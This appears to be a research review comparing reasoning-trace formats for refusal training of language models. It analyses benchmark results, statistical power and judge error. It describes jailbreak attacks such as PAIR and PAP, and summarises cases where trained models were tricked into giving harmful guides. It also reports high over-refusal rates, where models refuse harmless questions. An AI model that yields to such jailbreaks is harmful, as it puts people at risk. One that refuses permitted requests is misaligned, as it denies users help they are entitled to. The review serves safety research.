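# Long reasoning traces, short reasoning and bare refusals as training targets for AI safety

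## What are the different ways to train a model to refuse?

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. In its simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a short apology, and train the model to produce the apology. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most commonly used approach. It is known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play or in a cipher, so that the model answers it.

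In *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason in writing about the company's safety rules before answering. The method combined long reasoning, a written policy and a further training stage using reinforcement learning. From 2025 on, researchers working with open models tested which of these matters. Much of their work varies only the training target, which is the text a model learns to produce in response to a harmful request.

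### Reasoning models and traces

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its thinking, called a trace, before it answers. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as a trace followed by an answer. OpenAI hid the traces of its o-series models from users, while DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, displayed them.

A model produces a reasoning trace the same way it produces an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. So the trace can change the answer that follows, and developers can train the trace by the same method as the answer.

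### The loss, and what fills it

That method is mostly supervised fine-tuning: further training in which the model learns to imitate given example responses. The training procedure shows the model a prompt and adjusts its parameters so that the example response becomes more probable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a manual page for a widely used open training library, gives the quantity to minimise, the loss, as the summed negative log-probability of the target's tokens. For a prompt *x*, a trace *t* of *m* tokens and an answer *a* of *n* tokens, that comes to

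$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, t, a_{<j})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. A token that the model already predicts with certainty adds nothing. A token with probability one half adds 0.69, and one with probability 1 in 100 adds 4.6. The prompt appears only as something to condition on: the model reads it but does not learn to write it. In the library this is a setting, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that the loss then covers the assistant's responses and ignores the user's messages.

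For example, if the trace has 400 tokens and the refusal has 12, the refusal makes up about 3% of the tokens in the loss, and the other 97% are safety analysis. Without the trace, the same 12 tokens make up nearly all of the loss, and the rest are the markers around the empty trace.

Token counts are a rough guide to what the model learns, though. After a trace that ends in "so I should refuse", the model has already decided, so the words "I'm sorry" are close to certain and add almost nothing to the loss. In a bare refusal, the model has only the prompt to go on and makes the entire decision in the first few tokens.

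### Five targets for one request

The table gives an invented example of each training target for a mildly harmful request, which asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without the flatmate noticing. The answer in each example is the same 12-token refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that request."

| Training target | Trace before the refusal |
|---|---|
| Full trace | "Okay, the user wants to read a flatmate's messages in secret. Why would someone ask this? Maybe they are worried about the flatmate, maybe there was a fight, maybe it is plain nosiness. Either way the flatmate hasn't agreed, and getting into someone's accounts without consent is illegal in many places. Could I just explain how messaging apps sync between devices? No, that would be the same help by another route…" (and so on for several paragraphs, ending in a decision to refuse) |
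| Short trace | "The user wants to read another person's private messages without consent. That invades the flatmate's privacy and may be illegal, so I should refuse." |
| Template trace | "Harassment: no. Hate: no. Violence: no. Self-harm: no. Misinformation: no. Privacy: yes, secret access to private messages. The request is unsafe, so I must refuse." |
| Fixed-thought refusal | "I should not answer this question!" |
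| Empty-thought refusal | (nothing) |

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) built four of these five from the same 200 harmful questions, each wrapped in 20 jailbreak templates. For their improved version of the full trace, they told DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks first and, if it found any, to refuse at once without considering other ways to meet the request. For the short trace, they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model without special reasoning training, to think about safety but keep its reasoning "short and precise". GPT-4o also wrote the template traces, using a list of eight harm categories and a worked example to copy. The empty-thought refusal is one fixed sentence after a blank trace, so it needed no model to write it.

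The resulting responses averaged 397 tokens with full traces, 155 with short ones, 176 with templates and 17 with empty ones. (Zhang and colleagues give no unit, but the figures fit tokens.) Template traces are therefore no shorter than short traces on average, but they are more rigid, because every request goes through the same list in the same format. DeepSeek-R1 generated the full traces and GPT-4o the short ones, so any difference between models trained on the two could come from the length of the traces or from the model that generated them.

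The three written traces are more similar in content than their lengths suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared them on one request for a poison recipe and found that each contained an analysis of the request, a safety check and a decision to refuse. Most of the extra length in the full trace came from considering other motives the user might have, such as curiosity.

The fixed-thought refusal comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which put the same sentence, shown in the table, before every refusal in an existing set. Those refusals are several sentences long, so "bare" means without reasoning about the request, not necessarily short. In the paper's printed example, the thought has 6 words and the answer has 34. Because the thought never varies, the model learns to predict it early in training, and the remaining loss comes almost entirely from the refusal.

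Trace length also changes how much the rest of the training set contributes to the loss. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Zhang and colleagues added 100 of these, averaging about 1,430 tokens, to each set of 1,000 refusals. If every token counts equally, those 100 examples make up 26% of the loss when the refusals come with full traces and 89% when the refusals are bare. A model trained on the bare refusals therefore spends most of its training imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers to harmless questions.

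### Where the targets come from

People rarely write these traces by hand. The usual method is distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model responds to the requests and a weaker "student" model trains on the responses. Jiang and colleagues made their SafeChain dataset this way. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model respond five times to each of 50,000 requests, kept a request only if all five responses passed an automatic safety check, and chose one of the five at random. The dataset has 40,000 examples, and a little over half are responses to harmless requests.

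In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) filtered far more strictly. They removed near-duplicates from about 530,000 harmful instructions, leaving 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each one with a matching safety policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team selected 1,000 of those to keep topics and sources balanced.

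Context distillation means generating responses with instructions in the prompt, then training the model to give those responses without the instructions. Putting a policy in the teacher's prompt is the first half of this method.

1. Insert the safety rules that bear on a request into the prompt.
2. Let a reasoning model write a trace and an answer that refer to those rules.
3. Delete the rules from the prompt.
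4. Train on the request, the trace and the answer.

After step 3, the trace still refers to rules that are no longer shown, so the model must learn their content to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues, in their work on reasoning with guidelines, used the same steps with instructions about how to reason. Their teacher model had to reason in several steps, reflect on them, and score the safety of its own reasoning from 0 to 1.

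The deleted instructions can still show up in the student's reasoning. While under attack, one model that Zhang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses reasoned that, "as per the instructions", its reply should start with "Sorry". That instruction was in the teacher's prompt, but the student treated it as part of its own.

A model can also write its own training data. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put a line before each harmful request telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained the model to produce the resulting traces from the request alone. For harmless requests, they left the line out.

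Any teacher will produce some bad responses, and most teams filter these out with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe, or as refusals. Lee and colleagues build this filter into the loss, giving an example full weight if the guard accepts it and zero weight otherwise.

This kind of filter catches harmful text, but it can miss harmless text that is bad to train on. Zhang and colleagues filtered DeepSeek-R1's uninstructed responses with ReasoningShield, a guard designed to read traces as well as answers. Most of the faults they had catalogued became rarer, but the share of one rose from 0.33 to 0.66. In traces with this fault, the reasoning rejects the harmful core of the request but wavers over harmless details, such as whether to refuse in the voice of the villain that the jailbreak asks for. The guard doesn't screen out these traces because they contain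 nothing unsafe.

### How the studies keep score

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, disguised or plain, to which the model gives a harmful answer, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues call much the same measure a "harmful score", and some teams report the reverse, a safety rate. The requests come from public collections. AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails contain harmful questions, StrongREJECT has about 310 requests that break common usage policies, and WildJailbreak has jailbreak prompts that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations.

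Two automated attacks, PAIR and PAP, come up often. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request repeatedly, based on the target model's replies. PAP rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal.

The test sets are often small. Zhang and colleagues used 50 AdvBench questions for each attack, so each question accounts for two percentage points, and the difference between 4% and 8% is two questions.

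Guard models also do most of the scoring, and they make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues hand-labelled 272 responses from six reasoning models and compared four automatic judges with those labels. Llama-Guard, Meta's guard model, did best, agreeing with the labels 88.2% of the time, while a search for stock refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time. These figures exclude cases that people found unclear. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard both to select the SafeChain training data and to score the models trained on it, which may favour whatever habits Llama-Guard accepts.

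The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends on whether the judge looks at the reasoning trace or only the answer. When the same team judged the two separately for DeepSeek's R1 models on StrongREJECT, 36.5% of the answers were unsafe. Another 22.4% of responses had a safe answer after an unsafe trace, so counting unsafe traces as failures too would raise the rate to 58.9%.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so the studies also need to measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. The standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 harmless questions that look dangerous ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the harmless questions look dangerous because of a single word that is innocent in context, as in "killing" a Python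 process, which means stopping a program.

Röttger and colleagues count full refusals separately from partial ones, in which the model declines and helps in the same reply. Llama 2, a Meta chat model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions under its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%, so the result can depend heavily on whether partial refusals are counted. Zhang and colleagues took their 100 harmless training examples from XSTest and tested on 150 others. Their over-refusal rates therefore describe questions much like those in training, and the models could well refuse harmless requests of a less familiar kind more often.

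The last group of tests checks whether safety training has damaged general ability, which in this literature mostly means mathematics and programming. MATH-500 has 500 high-school and competition problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones from an American invitational exam. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. LiveCodeBench uses recent problems from programming contests, and the version Zhang and colleagues ran has 166 of them.

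The AIME scores need the most caution because the exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues ran the exam four times per model and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but not the effect of having so few problems. Their smallest model scored 49.2% before any safety training and 52.5% after training on empty-thought refusals, an average gain of one problem.

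## How do long, short, templated and empty traces compare on the same models?

The most direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who published their final version at the ACL conference in July 2026. They fine-tuned the same models on responses to the same pool of harmful prompts, varying the reasoning in the responses. They concluded that short and templated traces make a model about as safe as long ones do. Their results rule out a very large difference between the three, but the test was too small to detect a moderate one. The training sets also differed in more than trace length.

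### The training sets and the test

The study covers four open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They include Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on responses from DeepSeek-R1.

The 200 harmful questions for the training sets came from HarmBench, and the 20 jailbreak templates turned them into 4,000 prompts. For each training target, the team collected responses to all 4,000, screened out the unsafe ones with ReasoningShield, and picked 1,000 of the rest at random. Adding the 100 harmless examples brought each set to 1,100. This is a small amount of training, since at the study's batch size of 48, one pass through a set updates the model's parameters only about 23 times.

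The study compares six targets. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace.)

- **Default CoT:** DeepSeek-R1 received the harmful prompt with no extra instructions. These responses averaged 566 tokens.
- **RealSafe CoT:** DeepSeek-R1 received instructions borrowed from another project, RealSafe-R1. They told it to look out for illegal or unethical requests, refuse clearly if the risk was very apparent, and otherwise do what the user asked. The average was 435 tokens.
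- **Improved CoT:** These are the full traces from the previous section, for which DeepSeek-R1 had to look for risks first and refuse at once. The instructions also covered harmful requests presented as fiction, and told it to keep harmful information out of the trace.
- **Short CoT, Template CoT and No CoT:** These are the short traces, template traces and empty-thought refusals from the previous section.

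The team wrote the Improved instructions after finding risky patterns in the Default traces, such as wavering over whether to comply. The Default responses are also shorter than DeepSeek-R1's usual output. They averaged 774 tokens before screening and sampling and 566 afterwards, while the average for the other written traces hardly changed. The screening seems to have removed many of the longest Default responses.

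The 50 AdvBench questions in the safety test were originally selected for PAIR to avoid near-duplicates. Each model received every question in its original wording, rewritten by PAP and rewritten by PAIR, for a total of 150 trials per model. PAIR had only three attempts per question, and the models always gave their single most likely response instead of sampling.

### Results

The table gives average attack success for the 7B model. The last column comes from the May 2025 preprint, which used a different training mix (4,000 maths problems instead of the 100 harmless questions) and a different guard model for screening.

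| Training target | Successful attacks out of 150 | Attack success rate | Rate in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 95 | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Default CoT | 57 | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Improved CoT | 10 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Short CoT | 11 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Template CoT | 6 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| No CoT | 95 | 63.3% | 40.7% |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's default long traces left the attack success rate at 38.0%, while training on long traces it wrote under new instructions brought the rate down to 6.7%. The content of a trace therefore mattered far more than its length.

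In the preprint, the 7B model let through 7 of 150 attacks whether it was trained on Improved, Short or Template traces. The preprint tested a partly different group of four models, from 3B to 32B. Adding up the results for all four, 29 of 600 attacks succeeded after training on Improved traces, 33 after Short and 22 after Template, or between 3.7% and 5.5%. After training on RealSafe traces, which are also long, 48 succeeded, or 8%.

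Empty-thought refusals gave much less consistent results. On the 7B model, attacks succeeded as often as before training. On Qwen3-14B, these refusals looked like the safest option, with only 2 successful attacks in 150 trials, but the model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 63.9% to 25.9% (from 106 to 43 of 166 problems solved). That drop would be expected if the model had learned to skip its reasoning on programming problems too.

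In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that empty-thought refusals performed well as a training target on three of the four models, with attack success between 7.3% and 12.7%. In the ACL version, they instead say that this target either fails to improve safety or damages reasoning, and that some minimal reasoning remains essential. The ACL results support the later view for an entirely blank trace.

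The study also prints one failed defence for each target, all under PAIR, and the failures look quite different:

- The model trained on Improved traces decided to refuse, began its answer with an apology, and then gave a step-by-step guide to fraud anyway.
- The model trained on Short traces treated a plan to sabotage a city's transport system as material for a film scene.
- The model trained on Template traces went through its checklist, then accepted the user's claim that the request was educational.
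- The model trained on empty-thought refusals didn't leave its trace blank. It reasoned at length about how to write the harmful guide.

One example per target can't show how common each failure is, but the last example points to a weakness of empty-thought refusals. Zhang and colleagues observe that models trained this way produce a blank trace when they identify a request as harmful, but may otherwise reason as usual and give an unsafe answer. Their training includes no examples of how to examine a doubtful request.

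General ability held up well with written traces. On the 7B model, average accuracy across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench was 58.8% with Default traces, 58.9% with Improved and 59.7% with Short. Over-refusal varied more. The model wrongly refused 4 of 150 questions (2.7%) with Default traces, 10 (6.7%) with Improved and 18 (12.0%) with Short.

### How large a difference could the test detect?

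The claim that short and long traces are comparable is based on results such as 10 successes against 11. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference the test could detect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If models A and B have success rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> on *n* independent trials each, the standard error of the difference is

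$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

and the smallest true difference that the test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\times \mathrm{SE}$$

For Improved and Short traces, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 10/150, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 11/150 and the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The difference is 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +6. The data are therefore consistent with short traces being anywhere from five points safer than long ones to six points less safe.

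The second formula needs an extra step because the standard error grows with the higher rate. If one model's true rate is 7%, the other's must be about 17% for the test to reliably tell them apart. If the other model were twice as vulnerable, at 14%, the test would miss the difference about half the time. If the other model's rate were lower, it would have to be about 1% or less for the test to reliably distinguish it from 7%.

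These figures treat the 150 trials as independent, but the trials reuse the same 50 questions, and some questions are probably easier to get answered than others, whatever the attack. If all three versions of a question always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 50 independent trials, and the detectable difference would grow from about 10 points to about 20. The real figure is somewhere in between. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how strongly results for the same question agree.

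Comparing the models question by question would help, because two models tend to fail on the same questions and that shared variation cancels out. This requires the individual results, since averages don't show which questions each model failed on. It would work less well for PAIR, which generates different prompts for each model. Overall, a fair estimate of the smallest detectable difference is 10 to 15 points.

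By that standard, the 31-point difference between Default and Improved traces is secure. It is about seven standard errors and would hold even in the worst case of overlapping questions. The differences between Improved, Short and Template traces are within the noise. Confirming that Template is safer than Short, at 4.0% against 7.3%, would take roughly 750 independent trials per model.

The preprint narrows the range somewhat, because a consistent 10-point disadvantage for short traces would probably have shown up in its 600 trials per target. Those trials repeat the same 50 questions 12 times each, so they aren't independent. If they were, the detectable difference would be about 4 points.

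The PAIR attack also adds noise because it samples its rewrites at random, so each run uses different prompts. Before any safety training, the 32B model had a PAIR attack success rate of 76% in the preprint and 64% in the ACL version, a difference of six questions, with the same listed settings.

Finally, the attacks were fairly weak, which can make models look more alike than they are. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed against one model and 3% against another. After three attempts, the chances of at least one success are 3% and 9%, a difference this test could easily miss. After 50 attempts, they are 39% and 78%.

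Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a real example using 50 AdvBench requests chosen in the same way. When Llama 2 responded once to each request with no jailbreak, the strictest judge they used on this test found no harmful responses. When it responded 100 times to each, the same judge found at least one harmful response to half of the requests.

### Length was not the only difference

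The long and short traces also came from different teachers. To check how much the teacher matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the targets with other teachers, again on the 7B model.

| Training target | Teacher | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default CoT | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 2.7% | 58.8% |
| Default CoT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 8.0% | 60.3% |
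| Improved CoT | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| Improved CoT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% | 13.3% | 58.3% |
| Short CoT | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Short CoT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7% | 8.0% | 59.0% |

Improved and Short traces beat Default traces whichever teacher wrote them, which supports the paper's conclusion that the overall trends hold. But the paper understates the teacher's effect when it calls it "slight". Switching from DeepSeek-R1 to Gemini raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 22 out of 150 for Improved traces, and switching from GPT-4o to Claude raised it from 11 to 22 for Short traces. Each change is about ten times the original difference between Improved and Short, though still close to the limit of what the test can detect.

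The extra runs make it less likely that length has a large effect. Across both teachers for each kind of trace, models trained on Improved traces let through 32 attacks in 300 trials, and those trained on Short traces let through 33. But the runs don't separate the effect of length from that of the teacher, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini wrote only long traces, while GPT-4o and Claude wrote only short ones. GPT-4o's short traces may have done well because of how GPT-4o writes, and short traces by DeepSeek-R1 might have done better or worse. The study also didn't include traces written by the trained model itself, which may suit it better than any outside teacher's.

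Zhang and colleagues also suggest that brevity might help because a short, direct trace leaves an attacker less room to manipulate the reasoning. If brevity does protect the model, the effect is too small to see in their results. PAIR, the strongest of the attacks, succeeded on 6 of 50 questions against Improved traces from DeepSeek-R1 and on 8 of 50 against Short traces from GPT-4o.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, seems to be less of a problem. It could have determined the result if it suited one kind of trace better than another, but of the four rates the team tried, the same one gave the lowest or nearly the lowest attack success for Improved, Short and Template traces.

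#### Jailbreaks in the training data

Every harmful prompt in the training sets was inside a jailbreak template. The test used different questions and different methods of disguise, but the models had seen a thousand examples of disguised requests that ended in refusal. The study therefore compares the targets only when training includes jailbreaks. Longer reasoning might matter more if a developer instead trained on plain harmful requests and hoped the model would learn to refuse disguised ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

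The models may also have learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. With Short traces from Claude, the 7B model answered 10 of the 50 harmful questions in their original wording but only 2 of the 50 that PAP had rewritten, although one would normally expect a disguise to make an attack more successful. The model had never seen an undisguised harmful request in its safety training, so it may have been less ready to refuse one. However, there was almost no such difference with Short traces from GPT-4o (2 questions against 1), and with Default traces from DeepSeek-R1 the disguised requests succeeded more often.

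#### One automatic judge

A single guard model decided which attacks had succeeded. Using the same judge for every model sounds fair, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why it may not be. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

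where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags.

Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless answers and 5% of the second's, the measured rates will be 5.5% and 9.3%, a difference of almost four points between equally safe models. False alarms matter most when attack success is low, as it is for Improved, Short and Template traces, because nearly all responses are then harmless.

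Judges make different errors on different models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, checked Llama Guard against human labels. The two agreed on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 77% from a 7B DeepSeek model and 79% from Qwen3-8B. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

The models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison start out identical, so the judge's errors on them may vary less than this. But training makes their responses differ in style and length, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges' error rates may depend on response length. Human labels for a sample of responses from models trained on each target would show whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

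### What the 100 harmless examples do

The 100 harmless questions make up only 9% of the training examples, but they have a large effect on over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues retrained the 7B model on Improved, Short and Template traces without them. Attack success fell from 4.0–7.3% to 1.3–2.0%, or 2 to 3 successes in 150 trials. But over-refusal rose from at most 12% to as much as 54.7%, or 82 of 150 harmless test questions. Reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original model's with or without the harmless examples.

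An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate. Leaving out 100 examples makes the model refuse more of everything, which lowers attack success by more than any switch between Improved, Short and Template traces. Improved traces from DeepSeek-R1 (6.7% attack success, 6.7% over-refusal) look slightly better than Short traces from GPT-4o (7.3% and 12.0%), but the difference in over-refusal is only 8 questions and could easily be chance.

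The benefit of the harmless examples is probably overstated, because they came from XSTest, as did the questions in the over-refusal test.

This advantage was absent from the preprint, where Zhang and colleagues mixed in maths problems and tested on all 250 harmless XSTest questions. The 7B model's over-refusal rate was 13.6% with Improved traces, 11.2% with Short and 16.4% with Template. In the ACL version, the rate was half as high with Improved traces and about the same with Short. Part of the change may be due to the limit on XSTest responses, which rose from 256 tokens in the preprint to 2,048 in the ACL version.

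The overlap also affects the study's comparison with two existing sets of safety-trained models, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. At 32B, Zhang and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 7.3% for their model with Improved traces, against 12.4% for STAR-1 and 16.0% for RealSafe-R1. The STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 rates appear to come from the older, 250-question version of the test, because they are identical to those in the preprint and 12.4% is 31 questions out of 250 but not a whole number out of 150. In the preprint, before the team trained on XSTest questions, their own 32B model wrongly refused 15.2%, which is between the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 rates.

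## What does training on bare refusals gain and cost?

Bare refusals are the cheapest training target, because nobody has to generate or check a trace. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues found that they stop nearly all harmful answers to plain requests, but that the model loses much of its ability to reason. The title is their name for this loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If *J* is a model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards, then

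$$\text{safety tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Later studies repeated the experiment with other models and gentler training, and in several of them the models lost almost no reasoning ability. Over-refusal, which Huang and colleagues did not measure, has been harder to avoid.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues started with three reasoning models that different teams had made from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They trained each for five epochs (passes through the data) on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal contains fixed-thought refusals, and the other set contains harmful requests from SafeChain with full traces. Neither set includes harmless requests. The table gives the results for the main model, s1.1-32B.

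| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

After training on DirectRefusal's thousand refusals, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three tests than the original chat model, so it had lost more than it gained from learning to reason. On MATH-500, its correct answers fell from 458 to 244, a drop far too large to be chance.

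The loss from SafeChain is less certain. It comes to 3 problems on AIME, 21 on MATH-500 and about 14 on GPQA, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Only the MATH-500 drop is larger than expected from chance, and only slightly.

For the other two models, the paper reports only GPQA as a measure of reasoning.

| Model | Measure | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
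| | GPQA | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| | GPQA | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal again removed most of the harmful answers, but it lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. On the DeepSeek model, SafeChain reduced both harmful answers and GPQA accuracy much less. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain didn't reduce harmful answers, and GPQA accuracy still fell by 8 points.

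The 0.8% figure comes from a safety test of 1,000 plain BeaverTails questions with no jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how the model handles disguised requests. DirectRefusal also had an advantage over SafeChain because its training questions came from BeaverTails too, while SafeChain's came from a different collection.

The low figure of 0.8% may also reflect a model that refuses too much. The original chat model, which had ordinary safety training, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions according to the same judge. One of the paper's examples of a "harmful" question asks for the f-word in Spanish, and one of the training prompts is "Say something bad". The trained model may therefore be refusing anything that sounds improper, but we can't tell without a test on harmless questions.

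### Later tests: jailbreaks and harmless questions

Lee and colleagues filled both gaps when they used DirectRefusal as a baseline for ThinkSafe. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They list WildJailbreak as the source of the 1,000 requests, so they may have copied DirectRefusal's format but not its exact data. Each cell shows the rate before and after training.

| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (plain) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Over-refusal, XSTest | Average reasoning accuracy |
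|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5 → 11.8% | 52.8 → 36.3% | 5.2 → 83.6% | 45.0 → 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1 → 5.8% | 51.1 → 35.8% | 1.2 → 61.6% | 64.9 → 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3 → 3.2% | 43.0 → 36.2% | 0.8 → 32.0% | 74.5 → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 1.9% | 38.4 → 28.1% | 0.4 → 37.6% | 76.1 → 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.2 → 0.6% | 35.1 → 23.2% | 1.6 → 35.2% | 82.6 → 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 → 0.3% | 36.5 → 21.1% | 1.6 → 39.2% | 82.7 → 82.4% |
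| R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.1 → 82.7% | 51.6 → 50.5% | 0.0 → 8.4% | 53.8 → 52.9% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 63.6 → 33.5% | 53.2 → 50.2% | 1.2 → 43.6% | 69.2 → 67.6% |
| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 54.0 → 0.6% | 49.7 → 32.6% | 0.4 → 50.0% | 67.7 → 62.9% |

The Llama-based 8B model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of plain requests, as good as Huang and colleagues' best result, but to 32.6% of jailbreak prompts, so testing on plain requests alone isn't enough.

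Over-refusal was severe. The smallest Qwen3 model refused 209 of 250 harmless questions. The rate fell as the models grew to 4 billion parameters, but stayed between 32% and 39% from there up to 32 billion.

The loss in reasoning performance, on the other hand, almost disappeared on most models. Seven models changed by less than 2 points, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, improved. The smallest Qwen3 model and the Llama-based one each lost more than 4 points.

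The lack of harmless training examples is one reason for the over-refusal, but the missing trace also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues also trained the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on STAR-1, which is the same size as DirectRefusal but has full traces. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers at the same rate on HarmBench after training on either set (24.4%), and at nearly the same rate on WildJailbreak (29.3% with STAR-1 and 28.1% with DirectRefusal). But it refused only 6.8% of harmless questions after training on STAR-1, compared with 37.6% after DirectRefusal. A plausible reason is that a model writing a trace has to name something wrong with the request, while "I should not answer this question!" fits any request. However, the two sets contain different requests, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace.

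Reasoning traces alone don't prevent over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusal traces it had written in response to about 40,000 harmful political prompts. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. When they added harmless requests to a similar training set, over-refusal was 15.2% if the answers to those requests came from an outside source and 5.2% if Qwen3-8B had written them. Zhang and colleagues' models also refused far more when their training left out harmless examples. Refusal training should therefore include harmless examples, whatever the traces look like.

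### How hard the training pushes

The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement about reasoning. Huang and colleagues updated all the model's parameters at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of that. When Zhang and colleagues tried higher rates on their 7B model, reasoning declined markedly, even though the training sets included written reasoning traces and harmless examples. A high enough learning rate can therefore damage reasoning even without training on bare refusals.

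The other difference is which parameters the training can change. Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, and α is a scaling constant. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can have. If *W* is 5,000 × 5,000, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers separately, but a rank-1 correction has only 10,000.

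Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training three DeepSeek models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the original DirectRefusal data. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their scores close to those of the original models, with slight drops in a few cases (the 14B model on programming, the 8B model on AIME) and some gains for the 7B model. A LoRA rank of 1 was enough to achieve this.

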